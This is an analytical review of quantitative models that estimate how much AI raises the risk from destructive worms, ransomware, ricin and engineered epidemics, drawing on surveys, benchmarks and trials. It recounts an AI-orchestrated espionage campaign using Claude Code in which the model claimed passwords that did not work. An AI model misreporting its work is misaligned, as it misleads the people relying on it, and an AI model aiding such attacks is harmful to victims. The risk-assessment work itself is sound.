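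GovAI infers from this that the main obstacle to creating a destructive worm is obtaining an "elite exploit", which is attack code that works remotely against software on more than 10 million systems, gives the attacker extensive control, and needs no action from the victim. NSA analysts took nearly a year to develop the most important of the leaked exploits, and brokers now pay $1 million to $7 million for such code.

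The leak also provides some evidence against this view. Anyone could download the tools, but no individual hacker is known to have used them to make a large destructive worm. The remaining work may be harder than it looks, or most companies may have installed Microsoft's fix before a lone hacker could finish.

### What the worms cost

The published damage figures for early worms are very unreliable. Johansmeyer's dataset lists $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom, but the original sources do not explain how they arrived at them. Many of the figures came from consultancies, which may have had an incentive to exaggerate. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Where sources disagreed, Johansmeyer chose the higher figure to show that even on high estimates, cyber risk is lower than many people claim. For another worm,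 Melissa, one source gives more than $1 billion, while its creator's plea agreement says more than $80 million. So the records from the years when worms were frequent can be used to count worms and measure their spread, but not to estimate what they cost.

GovAI found only one study of NotPetya that explains its method. Crosignani and colleagues (2023) added up $1.8 billion in losses that eight companies outside Ukraine had reported. They also compared those companies' customers with similar firms and found a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total of $9.1 billion is about $12 billion in today's money. It leaves out Ukrainian companies, although three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, and it counts a sale that moved to a competitor as a loss. A second method starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP, and gives a worldwide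 total of only $2.6 billion. GovAI's final estimates are about $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry.

Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry contained an off switch, which a security researcher triggered about seven hours into the attack. Infections had been doubling every 1.2 hours, so another four hours at that rate would have multiplied them by ten. After 13 more hours, WannaCry could have reached all of the roughly 400 million computers with a vulnerable version of Windows, if none had the fix. At the same cost per computer, the damage would have been $3.9 trillion.

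GovAI considers that figure far too high. A worm slows down as it runs out of new targets, defenders disconnect their machines, and a company that has already stopped work loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. Other methods give lower figures:

| Method | Damage |
|---|---|
| NotPetya's claimed share of Ukrainian GDP, applied to the world | $408 billion |
| Scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's for a worm that arrives by email | $85 billion to $193 billion |
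| Replacing 5 percent of the world's computers | $25 billion |

The last figure contains an arithmetic error. Five percent of 2 billion computers is 100 million, which would cost $50 billion at GovAI's price of $500 each. Overall, GovAI judges that the worst versions of the 2017 worms would have done around $100 billion in damage. For a worm released today, it uses $10 billion to $150 billion, though it gives the lower end as $1 billion in another passage.

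### The chance of a first attack

The worm model uses the five levels of attacker described earlier, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each level *i*, it multiplies capability (the probability that an attacker at that level could launch a destructive worm within a year) by willingness (the probability that at least one of them would do so if able). The product *pᵢ* is the yearly chance of an attack from that level. The expected damage is then

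**(1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)) × damages**

where ∏ means that the terms for all five levels are multiplied together. Each 1 − *pᵢ* is the chance that a level does not attack, so their product is the chance that none of them does. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one attack.

Capability has two parts: writing an elite exploit and doing everything else a worm requires. The last column below is the product of GovAI's median estimates for the baseline.

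| Attackers | Can write the exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | about 0% | 1% | 99% | about 0% |
| Individual professional hackers | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Criminal groups and similar organisations | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Some leading cyber states | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

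The attackers most willing to release a worm are the least able to, and the other way round. A model with one average capability and one average willingness for everybody would miss this and greatly overstate the risk. With the five levels kept apart, the chance of at least one attack is

**1 − (0.99993 × 0.9992 × 0.987 × 0.971) ≈ 4.2% per year**

or about one attack every 24 years. The middle of the damage range on a logarithmic scale is √(10 × 150), or about $39 billion, which gives an expected damage of $1.6 billion a year. With a lower end of $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the middle falls to $12 billion and the expected damage to $0.5 billion.

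The calculation stops at the first attack because that attack would change the risk of another. Companies might improve their security, or other hackers might copy the method, and GovAI saw no good way to model either response. Another reason is that AI companies' safety policies are meant to prevent sudden disasters that come before society has had time to react. Stopping at the first success would make almost no difference for an epidemic that happens once in several centuries, but it would make no sense for ransomware, since the groups in that model succeed 128 times a year.

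The formula treats the five levels of attacker as independent, although in 2017 a single leak helped attackers at two of those levels strike within two months. It also applies the same damages to every attacker. A state might try to confine a worm to one country, while some of the people GovAI surveyed thought less skilled attackers were more likely to cause massive damage by accident.

### Where the estimates disagree

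GovAI ran the first round of its survey in July and August 2025, and the second in December 2025 and January 2026. The capability and willingness estimates below come from the second round, which had only four experts. Respondents had read a short version of the report without GovAI's own numbers, and they did not discuss their answers with each other. GovAI did not ask them how much damage a single attack would do, so that factor rests on GovAI's judgment alone.

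The median estimates broadly agree that at least one hobbyist would be willing and that hobbyists are not able, although individual answers on willingness ranged from close to 0 to more than 60 percent at every level. The medians for more capable attackers were much further apart:

| Attackers | Can write the exploit: GovAI / experts / superforecasters | At least one is willing: GovAI / experts / superforecasters |
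|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups and similar organisations | 6% / 1% / 25% | 4% / 60% / 90% |
| Some leading cyber states | 33% / 27% / 70% | 4% / 57% / 18% |
| The most capable states | 95% / 94% / 95% | 3% / 35% / 5% |

The estimates of capability look closer together than they are, because GovAI found the evidence for the first two rows ambiguous and moved its own figures towards the survey's. The experts also disagreed among themselves. Some gave states such as North Korea a 1 to 5 percent chance of being able to write an elite exploit, while several others gave more than 50 percent.

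Past behaviour gives some support to GovAI's low estimates of willingness. In 2008 the criminals behind a worm called Conficker found that it had spread too widely and attracted too much attention to be useful to them. North Korea collected at most about $250,000 from its WannaCry worm, but up to $1.5 billion from a targeted theft from a cryptocurrency exchange. But these examples show only that worms are usually a bad way to make money, which is little evidence of how willing a terrorist group or a state at war would be to use one.

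The formula gives a yearly chance of an attack of about 4 percent using GovAI's medians, 26 percent using the superforecasters' and 38 percent using the experts'. These figures are rough because a product of medians can differ from the median of the products. The three groups also disagree about who would attack. In the experts' estimates, most of the risk comes from the most capable states, while in the superforecasters' it comes mainly from criminal groups and states such as North Korea.

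There have been too few attacks to show which estimate is right. Two in about 16 years is a rate of 13 percent a year, but the method used earlier for biological plots gives a 95 percent range of about 1.5 to 36 percent. GovAI's figure and the superforecasters' both fall inside that range, and the experts' is just above it. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because it assumes the two attacks were independent, and both worms depended on the same leak. Counting them as one event would give a range of about 0.2 to 30 percent.

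The record of damage is even thinner. With damage of $1 billion from WannaCry and $10 billion from NotPetya, the average over those years is about $0.7 billion a year, 91 percent of it from NotPetya. If WannaCry had done $100 billion in damage, the average would be nearly $7 billion a year.

### What AI would add

GovAI supposes that a study has found that the most capable AI models enable a quarter of individual professional hackers to write elite exploits after three months of full-time work. In this scenario, anyone can download the models, which have no safeguards. The factor model gives roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in additional expected damage, assuming that defenders gain nothing from AI.

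Most of that increase does not seem to come from the professional hackers themselves. Replacing the 0.1 percent in the first table with 25 percent, and leaving everything else as it was, gives

**0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85 = 1.7% per year**

for this level. The total chance of an attack rises from 4.2 to 5.8 percent, which adds only about $0.6 billion a year at $39 billion per attack. To reach the published range, AI must also help other attackers, or help with the rest of the work. GovAI thinks both are plausible, since an AI system that can write exploits is probably a good programmer in general.

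The 1.7 percent may itself be too low. GovAI assumes that all attackers at one level are equally capable, so the model treats 25 percent as a one-in-four chance that every professional hacker can write the exploit. The scenario describes something else, in which a quarter of them can. An 85 percent chance that at least one hacker is willing corresponds to an average of 1.9 willing hackers. If 2 percent of hackers (25 percent of 8 percent) can do the whole job, and the willing are no more or less skilled than the rest, the chance that at least one is both willing and able is

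**1 − e^(−1.9 × 0.02) ≈ 3.7% per year**

or about twice as high.

In the first round of the survey, GovAI also asked for the overall risk in 2026 without splitting it into factors. The table gives the median answers. The baselines in its first two rows are calculated from the reported increases.

| Estimate for 2026 | Baseline | With the AI scenario | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, experts | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
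| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 times |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 times |

GovAI finds the baselines for expected damage implausible because they are about ten times what the historical record suggests. Much of the excess could come from small probabilities of extreme damage. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 percent chance of $1 trillion to $10 trillion in damage, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage. The three- to fivefold increases may be more reliable than the dollar amounts, but only if respondents overestimated the risk by the same factor with and without AI.

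### After the survey

When the survey began, AI models were good at finding flaws in software but poor at writing code to exploit them. The median expert expected the AI scenario to come true in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, though another section of the report gives 2032 and 2030. Both groups made their forecasts before the AI company Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, and GovAI says the forecasts now appear conservative.

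Mythos wrote 181 working exploits when Anthropic tested it on flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts on the same flaws. Mythos also wrote an exploit that gave complete control of a machine without any action by the victim, but it worked only on an operating system that few servers use. None of the exploits that GovAI reviewed fully met its definition of an elite exploit. Anthropic's specialists ran these tests with large computing budgets, so the results do not show what a moderately skilled hacker could do. Still, GovAI could not rule out that a freely available version of such a model, without safeguards, would make the scenario real.

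*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) describes a prototype worm that uses AI to work out its attacks as it runs, whereas earlier worms followed fixed instructions. The researchers built it in an isolated virtual environment, as Scientific American reported, and withheld some details. GovAI's model leaves out worms that change after release, though GovAI acknowledges that they might do severe damage without an elite exploit. If so, the need for such an exploit, which is the main obstacle in the model, would not stop them, and the model's estimates of capability would be too low. The prototype provides no evidence about who would release such a worm or what it would cost.

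### Poisonings, a biological harm with cases to count

Some biological crimes resemble ransomware more than they resemble epidemics. The poison ricin, for example, does not spread from person to person. The record that Kim and Potluri used for their threat score contains at least 20 major ricin events since 1975, with six deaths. That is about 0.4 events a year and 0.3 deaths per event:

**0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 deaths per year**

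At the $8.75 million per death used earlier, this comes to about $1 million a year, or a hundredth of the ransomware baseline.

A count of 20 has a 95 percent range of 12 to 31 from chance alone, so the top is about two and a half times the bottom. For the two worms since 2009, the top is 30 times the bottom, so by this measure the data are better for a biological crime than for a cyberattack.

The number of attempts is much less certain, because most may never become public. But as with ransomware, a modeller who starts from recorded deaths does not need to know how many attempts failed. The estimate would be too low only if doctors mistook fatal poisonings for natural illness.

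The four cases show that the domain does not determine how much data a modeller has:

| | The attacker has to reach each victim | The harm spreads by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | Ransomware: thousands of recorded cases, limited losses | Destructive worms: two large cases since 2009, one with about 90 percent of the damage |
| **Biological** | Ricin: at least 20 major events since 1975, six deaths | Epidemic started by a small group: no cases, possibly millions of deaths |

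The heavy-tailed harms are in the right-hand column, because a single release can reach victims the attacker never chose. Worms became rare only after software companies made them harder to write. Several appeared in 2003, so their ability to spread by themselves does not explain their rarity.

The domain still makes some difference within the right-hand column. The early worms showed that many individuals will release one if they can, whereas Righetti had to estimate the motive for starting an epidemic from other crimes. Exploits have market prices, which indicate how hard they are to develop. Researchers can also build and study a worm in an isolated virtual environment, but they cannot release a virus into a population to see whether it would cause an epidemic.

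## How AI's effect is estimated in each chain

The ransomware baseline is better documented than the epidemic baseline, but neither shows how much AI would change the risk. To estimate AI uplift, modellers start from a real or hypothetical test of an AI system and judge how its result would change each factor in the chain. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to changes in a factor, so they ask experts to estimate the connection. Righetti starts from a hypothetical laboratory trial whose result would apply directly to one factor, but about two-thirds of the increase he calculates comes from further assumptions.

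### From a benchmark score to a changed factor

Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected all but two, often because the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI model to grade the answers. They used Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles, to help estimate factors that involve cryptography or the inventive use of tools. They used BountyBench for factors that depend on breaking into software in actual use. In BountyBench, an AI system has to detect, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws, taken from schemes in which companies pay outsiders to find weaknesses.

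The tasks were then ranked by difficulty. The Cybench ranking uses the time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle. BountyBench has no comparable measure, so AI models ranked its tasks in four ways, and an expert checked part of the combined ranking.

The estimators then considered five tasks from each benchmark. For every factor, they estimated what its value would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. A modeller can then find the hardest task a new AI system solves and look up the corresponding value of each factor.

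To save time, the estimators skipped any step that already succeeds at least 85 percent of the time. In the ransomware scenario this leaves four of the nine steps at their baseline values, which limits how far AI can raise the success probability. If AI made the attacker perfect at the other five steps, the result would be

**0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 59%**

or about nine times the baseline of 6.4 percent.

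The method has some known weaknesses. An AI system that solves a hard task may still fail an easier one. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the nine scenarios depend on it. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not use AI to improve their security. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets past an AI system's safeguards. A probability of 50 percent would cut the estimated increase by about half.

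### What the cyber models estimate

Murray and colleagues compare the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first is the best available in October 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of Cybench and OpenAI's o3 solved 12.5 percent of BountyBench. The second is a hypothetical AI system that solves every task in both benchmarks.

With AI at its October 2025 level, expected harm is above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rises further if AI can solve every task. The increase at the October 2025 level is largest for phishing by amateurs, because AI systems can already write personalised emails and collect information about the people targeted.

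The two exceptions are espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, where estimated harm falls. Part of the reason given is that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other part is a side effect of how the estimators stated their uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models use a distribution with this mean:

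**mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6**

The ransomware model gives a range of 1 to 40 groups, with 10 as the most likely value. If the ends are the lowest and highest possible values, the mean is 13.5. Suppose an estimator thinks AI makes no difference and keeps 10 as the most likely value, but gives a narrower range of 5 to 15. The mean falls to 10, which lowers the factor by 26 percent. If the same thing happened to all four factors, expected harm would fall by 70 percent.

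Murray and colleagues use logarithms to measure how much each factor contributes to the increase, because expected harm is a product of the factors and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If AI doubled the number of attackers, quadrupled the success probability and changed nothing else, expected harm would rise eightfold. The number of attackers would account for a third of the change (ln 2 / ln 8) and the success probability for two-thirds (ln 4 / ln 8).

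No single factor dominates across the nine scenarios. The attempt rate is never the largest contributor, because the estimators reasoned that attackers who strike more often need more infrastructure and are more likely to be caught.

These patterns are weak evidence about real attacks, because human experts estimated AI uplift only for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used an AI model to simulate several experts. In the one scenario that both groups covered, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The lack of a dominant factor may therefore result from how the AI model makes estimates.

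Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models can still help with relative questions, such as which protections to improve first. The estimated fall in two scenarios suggests treating those answers with caution too, since the way estimators state their ranges can affect whether a result is a rise or a fall.

### Simulated and real attacks with AI

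Tests on practice networks resemble an attack more closely than separate puzzles do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In *Our Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

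With only ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent. The practice network had no defenders to respond to an intruder, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them.

The 30 percent can't be put directly into the ransomware chain, because it comes from a practice network where nobody was trying to notice and stop the attack. The chain's probability of completing every step after getting into the network is 0.064 / 0.60, or about 11 percent, which is an estimate for human criminals facing companies that may notice and stop them. Replacing the 11 percent with the 30 percent would make AI seem to nearly triple the probability, but some of the increase could come from the lack of defenders. To estimate AI's effect,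 a modeller would need to know how human criminals perform on the same practice network, with and without the AI model.

Evidence from real attacks reflects the presence of defenders, but it has other gaps. *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The AI also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

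If the group broke into between two and five organisations, its success rate was 7 to 17 percent. That rate doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows how many of the same targets the group would have broken into without AI.

The division of labour may be more useful for estimating the attempt rate. If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets. This is an upper limit, since the group may lack suitable targets or time to read what it steals, and faster attacks may be easier to detect. Still, such an increase seems to conflict with the estimates of Murray and colleagues, in which AI at the October 2025 level slightly reduced state espionage. The campaign shows that a capable group found AI useful enough to hand over most of the work, though a single campaign is not enough to show that total espionage increased.

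### A biological scenario

Righetti describes a future AI system by two test results. In the first, a randomised trial, the system enables an extra 10 percent of people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering to produce an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the second, a panel of judges gives an average score of 7 out of 9 to attack plans that such people write using the system. Teams with only internet access scored 3.5 on the same scale in a 2023 study.

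He then estimates how each factor would change if no one took any measures to reduce the risk:

| Group | Laboratory success | Operational success | Attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 20% → 40% | 65%, unchanged | 0.3, unchanged |
| Bachelor's degrees in science and engineering | 1% → 11% | 26%, unchanged | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 0.05% → 1% | 26%, unchanged | 0.01 → 0.02 |

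In his simulation, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to 1.05 percent, with a range of 0.15 to 12.75 percent. The rounded factors in the table give nearly the same result. Multiplying them by the size of each group gives the expected number of releases per year:

**0.0117 + 0.0343 + 0.0104 ≈ 0.056**

where the three terms are for people with doctorates, people with bachelor's degrees and everyone else. One release in five leads to an epidemic, so the yearly probability is about 1.1 percent.

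Of the changed values, only the laboratory success rate, which rises from 1 to 11 percent, comes directly from the hypothetical trial. The others are Righetti's judgments about what else would probably happen. The table below adds the changes one at a time.

| Change, added to those above it | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% |
| Laboratory success of people with bachelor's degrees rises to 11% | 0.47% |
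| Laboratory success of people with doctorates rises to 40% | 0.58% |
| Laboratory success of others rises to 1% | 0.68% |
| Attempt rate doubles for everyone without a doctorate | 1.1% |

The trial result alone therefore roughly triples the risk. Including all the changes in laboratory success, but keeping the attempt rates fixed, gives a probability of about 0.7 percent. Doubling the attempt rates adds the remaining 0.4 percentage points, almost half of the total increase.

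Righetti explains in a footnote that he doubles the rate of attempts because more people may be willing to try if they know that AI makes success much more likely. This is plausible, and it fits his argument that biologists try more often than others partly because they expect to succeed. But he offers no data to show that the rate would double rather than stay the same or rise tenfold, and the laboratory trial would not measure this.

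The effect of doubling the attempt rates depends on the other changes. If laboratory success stays at its baseline, doubling them adds only about 0.04 percentage points, because few people without doctorates could succeed. The increase is ten times as large once AI has made many more of them capable. Righetti shows the same interaction with larger changes. If laboratory success for people with bachelor's degrees alone rises to 10 percent, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their attempt rate rises, to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

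The estimated uplift also depends on the baseline attempt rates, which have nothing to do with AI. For both groups without doctorates, the bottom of Righetti's range is 0.003 attempts per million people a year. If both groups start at that rate and AI doubles it to 0.006, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from about 0.12 percent to 0.37 percent. Risk then triples instead of rising sevenfold, although the AI system has the same abilities. Almost half of the increase in this case comes from people with doctorates, whom the hypothetical trial would not have tested.

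Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning has no net effect on operational success. Better plans should raise the success rate, but the average skill of the people who reach this stage could fall. In the baseline, people without doctorates who can produce a virus are unusually capable, and this would change if AI helped many less capable people succeed in the laboratory. There is no evidence that the two effects are equal. If operational success for people without doctorates rose from 26 to 50 percent, the chance of an epidemic would be about 2 percent a year instead of 1.1.

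The six subject-matter experts who reviewed the model expected less uplift than Righetti did. Their median estimate tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 percent a year. They expected the number of people able to carry out an attack to rise from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti estimates a rise from 89,000 to 981,000.

In a further scenario, AI also helps attackers identify a virus that would spread well. This raises the chance that a release causes an epidemic from 20 to 30 percent and the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly probability of an epidemic increases only slightly, to 1.3 percent, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, compared with 14,000 when AI helps only with laboratory work and planning.

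The worm model also begins with a hypothetical study of how many hackers AI enables to write a powerful exploit. Researchers have now run a real trial that resembles the hypothetical one for biology.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Righetti is one of the paper's two senior authors. The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Of the 153 participants, 81 percent were undergraduates, and most had very little laboratory experience.

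The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat each of the five tasks as often as they liked. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

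The main outcome was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The interval is wide because few people finished. If the true success rate were 6.6 percent without AI and twice that with it, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This trial had about a quarter as many per group.

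Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that AI helps. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

Some other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and more people in the AI group than in the other group completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases.

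The models often gave wrong answers in a task that required analysing genetic sequences and recommending materials. People with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those who used AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial informs laboratory success for people without doctorates. For that purpose the effect on a typical task is not quite the right number, because an attacker has to complete the whole sequence. For the three central tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimate a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to people with bachelor's degrees in Righetti's chain, this gives

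**1% × 1.32 ≈ 1.3%**

and the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 0.16 percent. Using the ends of the interval instead gives 0.14 and 0.20 percent.

The trial also provides rough evidence that the models of mid-2025 had not reached Righetti's laboratory threshold of 10 extra percentage points. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 points lower than the other group's, with a 95 percent range from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher, which excludes a 10-point gain. The comparison is inexact because the threshold refers to graduates who work for three months on an influenza virus, while the participants were mostly undergraduates who worked for eight weeks on a substitute.

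The success rate without AI may matter as much as the difference between the groups. Righetti's baseline for people with bachelor's degrees is 1 percent, and the forecasters he surveyed put the chance of success after three months at 0.8 percent. In the trial, 6.6 percent of people succeeded in eight weeks without AI, with a 95 percent range of about 3 to 14 percent. The forecasters may still be right if the substitute is easier to produce than influenza. Righetti also assumes that half of would-be attackers give up within two months, while 84 percent of the participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Adjusting for this difference would reduce the trial's rate to about 3 percent, which is within Righetti's range of 0.1 to 4 percent but three times his best guess.

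Such a trial cannot measure the other factors. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and no one had to hide from the police, so the trial did not measure operational success. The participants had no wish to harm anyone, so it could not show whether AI makes people more willing to attempt an attack. It also did not include people with doctorates, or estimate how likely a release is to cause an epidemic or how many people would die.

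Its results also come from the AI models of mid-2025, which companies have since replaced with more capable ones. Users may now be more skilled than the participants, who had only four hours of training in how to use AI. A new trial could produce a different result, but it would take months to run, and its models might also be out of date by then.

Hong and colleagues note that AI models were already outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks, yet the trial found no significant increase in completed work. This is a reason for caution about the cyber models, whose estimates of what people could do are also based on how AI systems perform on tests.

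### The dispute over biological uplift

Before the trial, researchers had little direct evidence about how AI affects laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) reviewed the existing studies and found that many were speculative or had weak methods. It concluded that the AI models of the time did not pose an immediate biological risk and that better tests were needed to assess future models.

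Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached a different conclusion about models from the same period in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper. They argue that safety assessments overestimate the need for tacit knowledge, citing people without formal training who have carried out complex technical work. They also found that three AI models could accurately describe the steps for recreating a known virus, though their evaluation did not require anyone to follow the instructions in a laboratory.

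The trial partly supports each side. Nine beginners completed the central tasks without a teacher, five of them without AI, so hands-on training is not strictly necessary. But 94 percent of participants failed, including 73 of the 77 who could ask an AI model for help at any time. Accurate instructions, when the models gave them, were not enough for most people to complete the tasks in eight weeks.

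AI companies have since expressed more concern than the 2024 review did. Righetti cites OpenAI's 2025 warning that its models were close to being able to give beginners meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) deals mainly with a different danger, the creation of new weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for this danger because it was still weak at open-ended scientific reasoning. The company was less certain how much the model could speed up experts' work.

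That uncertainty affects the estimated risk even if attackers use only known viruses. If AI doubled laboratory success for people with doctorates and changed nothing else, the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 0.27 percent. That is a larger increase than the top of the trial's range implies for people with bachelor's degrees.

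## How far expert judgment can replace data

Nearly every estimate of AI uplift in the two attack chains depends on expert judgment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that cyber experts can draw on decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws, whereas biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. The cyber records mainly help experts estimate the baseline risk without AI.

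### Nine cyber experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part in their study. The study used a version of the Delphi method, with two rounds of estimates and a discussion in between. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains that asking for all four helps to reduce overconfidence.

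With ten factors and five benchmark tasks for each, every expert had up to 50 sets of estimates to make and then reconsider in a second round. The process can take weeks or months. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier workshop that allowed only 15 minutes per task, including five minutes of discussion. The experts there estimated an attacker's chance of creating malicious software with AI's help. The organisers told them that the chance without AI was 25 percent, a figure from professional forecasters. If that figure was wrong, it probably pushed all the experts' answers in the same direction.

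In the later study, the experts disagreed most about quantities (attackers, attempts and damage). This disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities did not grow. Most of the disagreement about total risk therefore probably comes from the quantities.

One expert with an extreme view can also have a large effect on the average. Suppose that eight experts think AI will double the risk and one thinks it will multiply the risk by 100. If all nine have equal weight, the average increase is

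**(8 × 2 + 100) / 9 ≈ 13 times**

which is far more than eight of the nine expect. Something similar seems to have happened in the study, because the average of the simulated results was higher than at least three-quarters of them.

Murray and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the estimates with, so they checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as people might if they knew their views were unusual. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose together. The experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some of them may have been consistently too confident or not confident enough. One expert's estimate for the case with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task linked to a factor, regardless of difficulty.

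### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to answer as each of five invented cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower.

Errors in several quantities multiply. If the estimates for actors, attempts and damage were each 54 percent too low, the total would be

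**0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.10**

or a tenth of the correct value. Differences of this size could explain why the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

Other AI models make different errors. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) found that simulated experts based on Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates of uplift in the number of attackers and attempts than human experts did, at least when the hypothetical AI system was very capable. Those based on GPT-5.1 stayed closer to the human estimates. Switching AI models could therefore change the estimated risk a great deal.

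The agreement between human and simulated experts on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because both start from the same baseline and neither can go above 100 percent. In *Scalable Delphi*, the largest disagreement about a probability concerned a puzzle that took the fastest human team a long time to solve. The human experts noticed that the long solving time made the puzzle look harder than it was. They put the chance of creating malicious software with an AI system that could solve the puzzle at 30 to 39 percent, while the simulated experts put it at 51 to 61 percent.

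Simulated experts also agree with one another more than human experts do, perhaps because the same AI model generates all five experts' opinions, so they aren't independent. In the study by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though their instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop, says human experts are the most valid source of estimates but are scarce. It recommends using simulated experts in the same structured process as people, with human experts adding knowledge of the subject. It leaves open whether superforecasters could judge how much AI helps with a single step of a cyberattack.

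### Surveys of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters that Righetti used for several factors. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert estimated a 0.3 percent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

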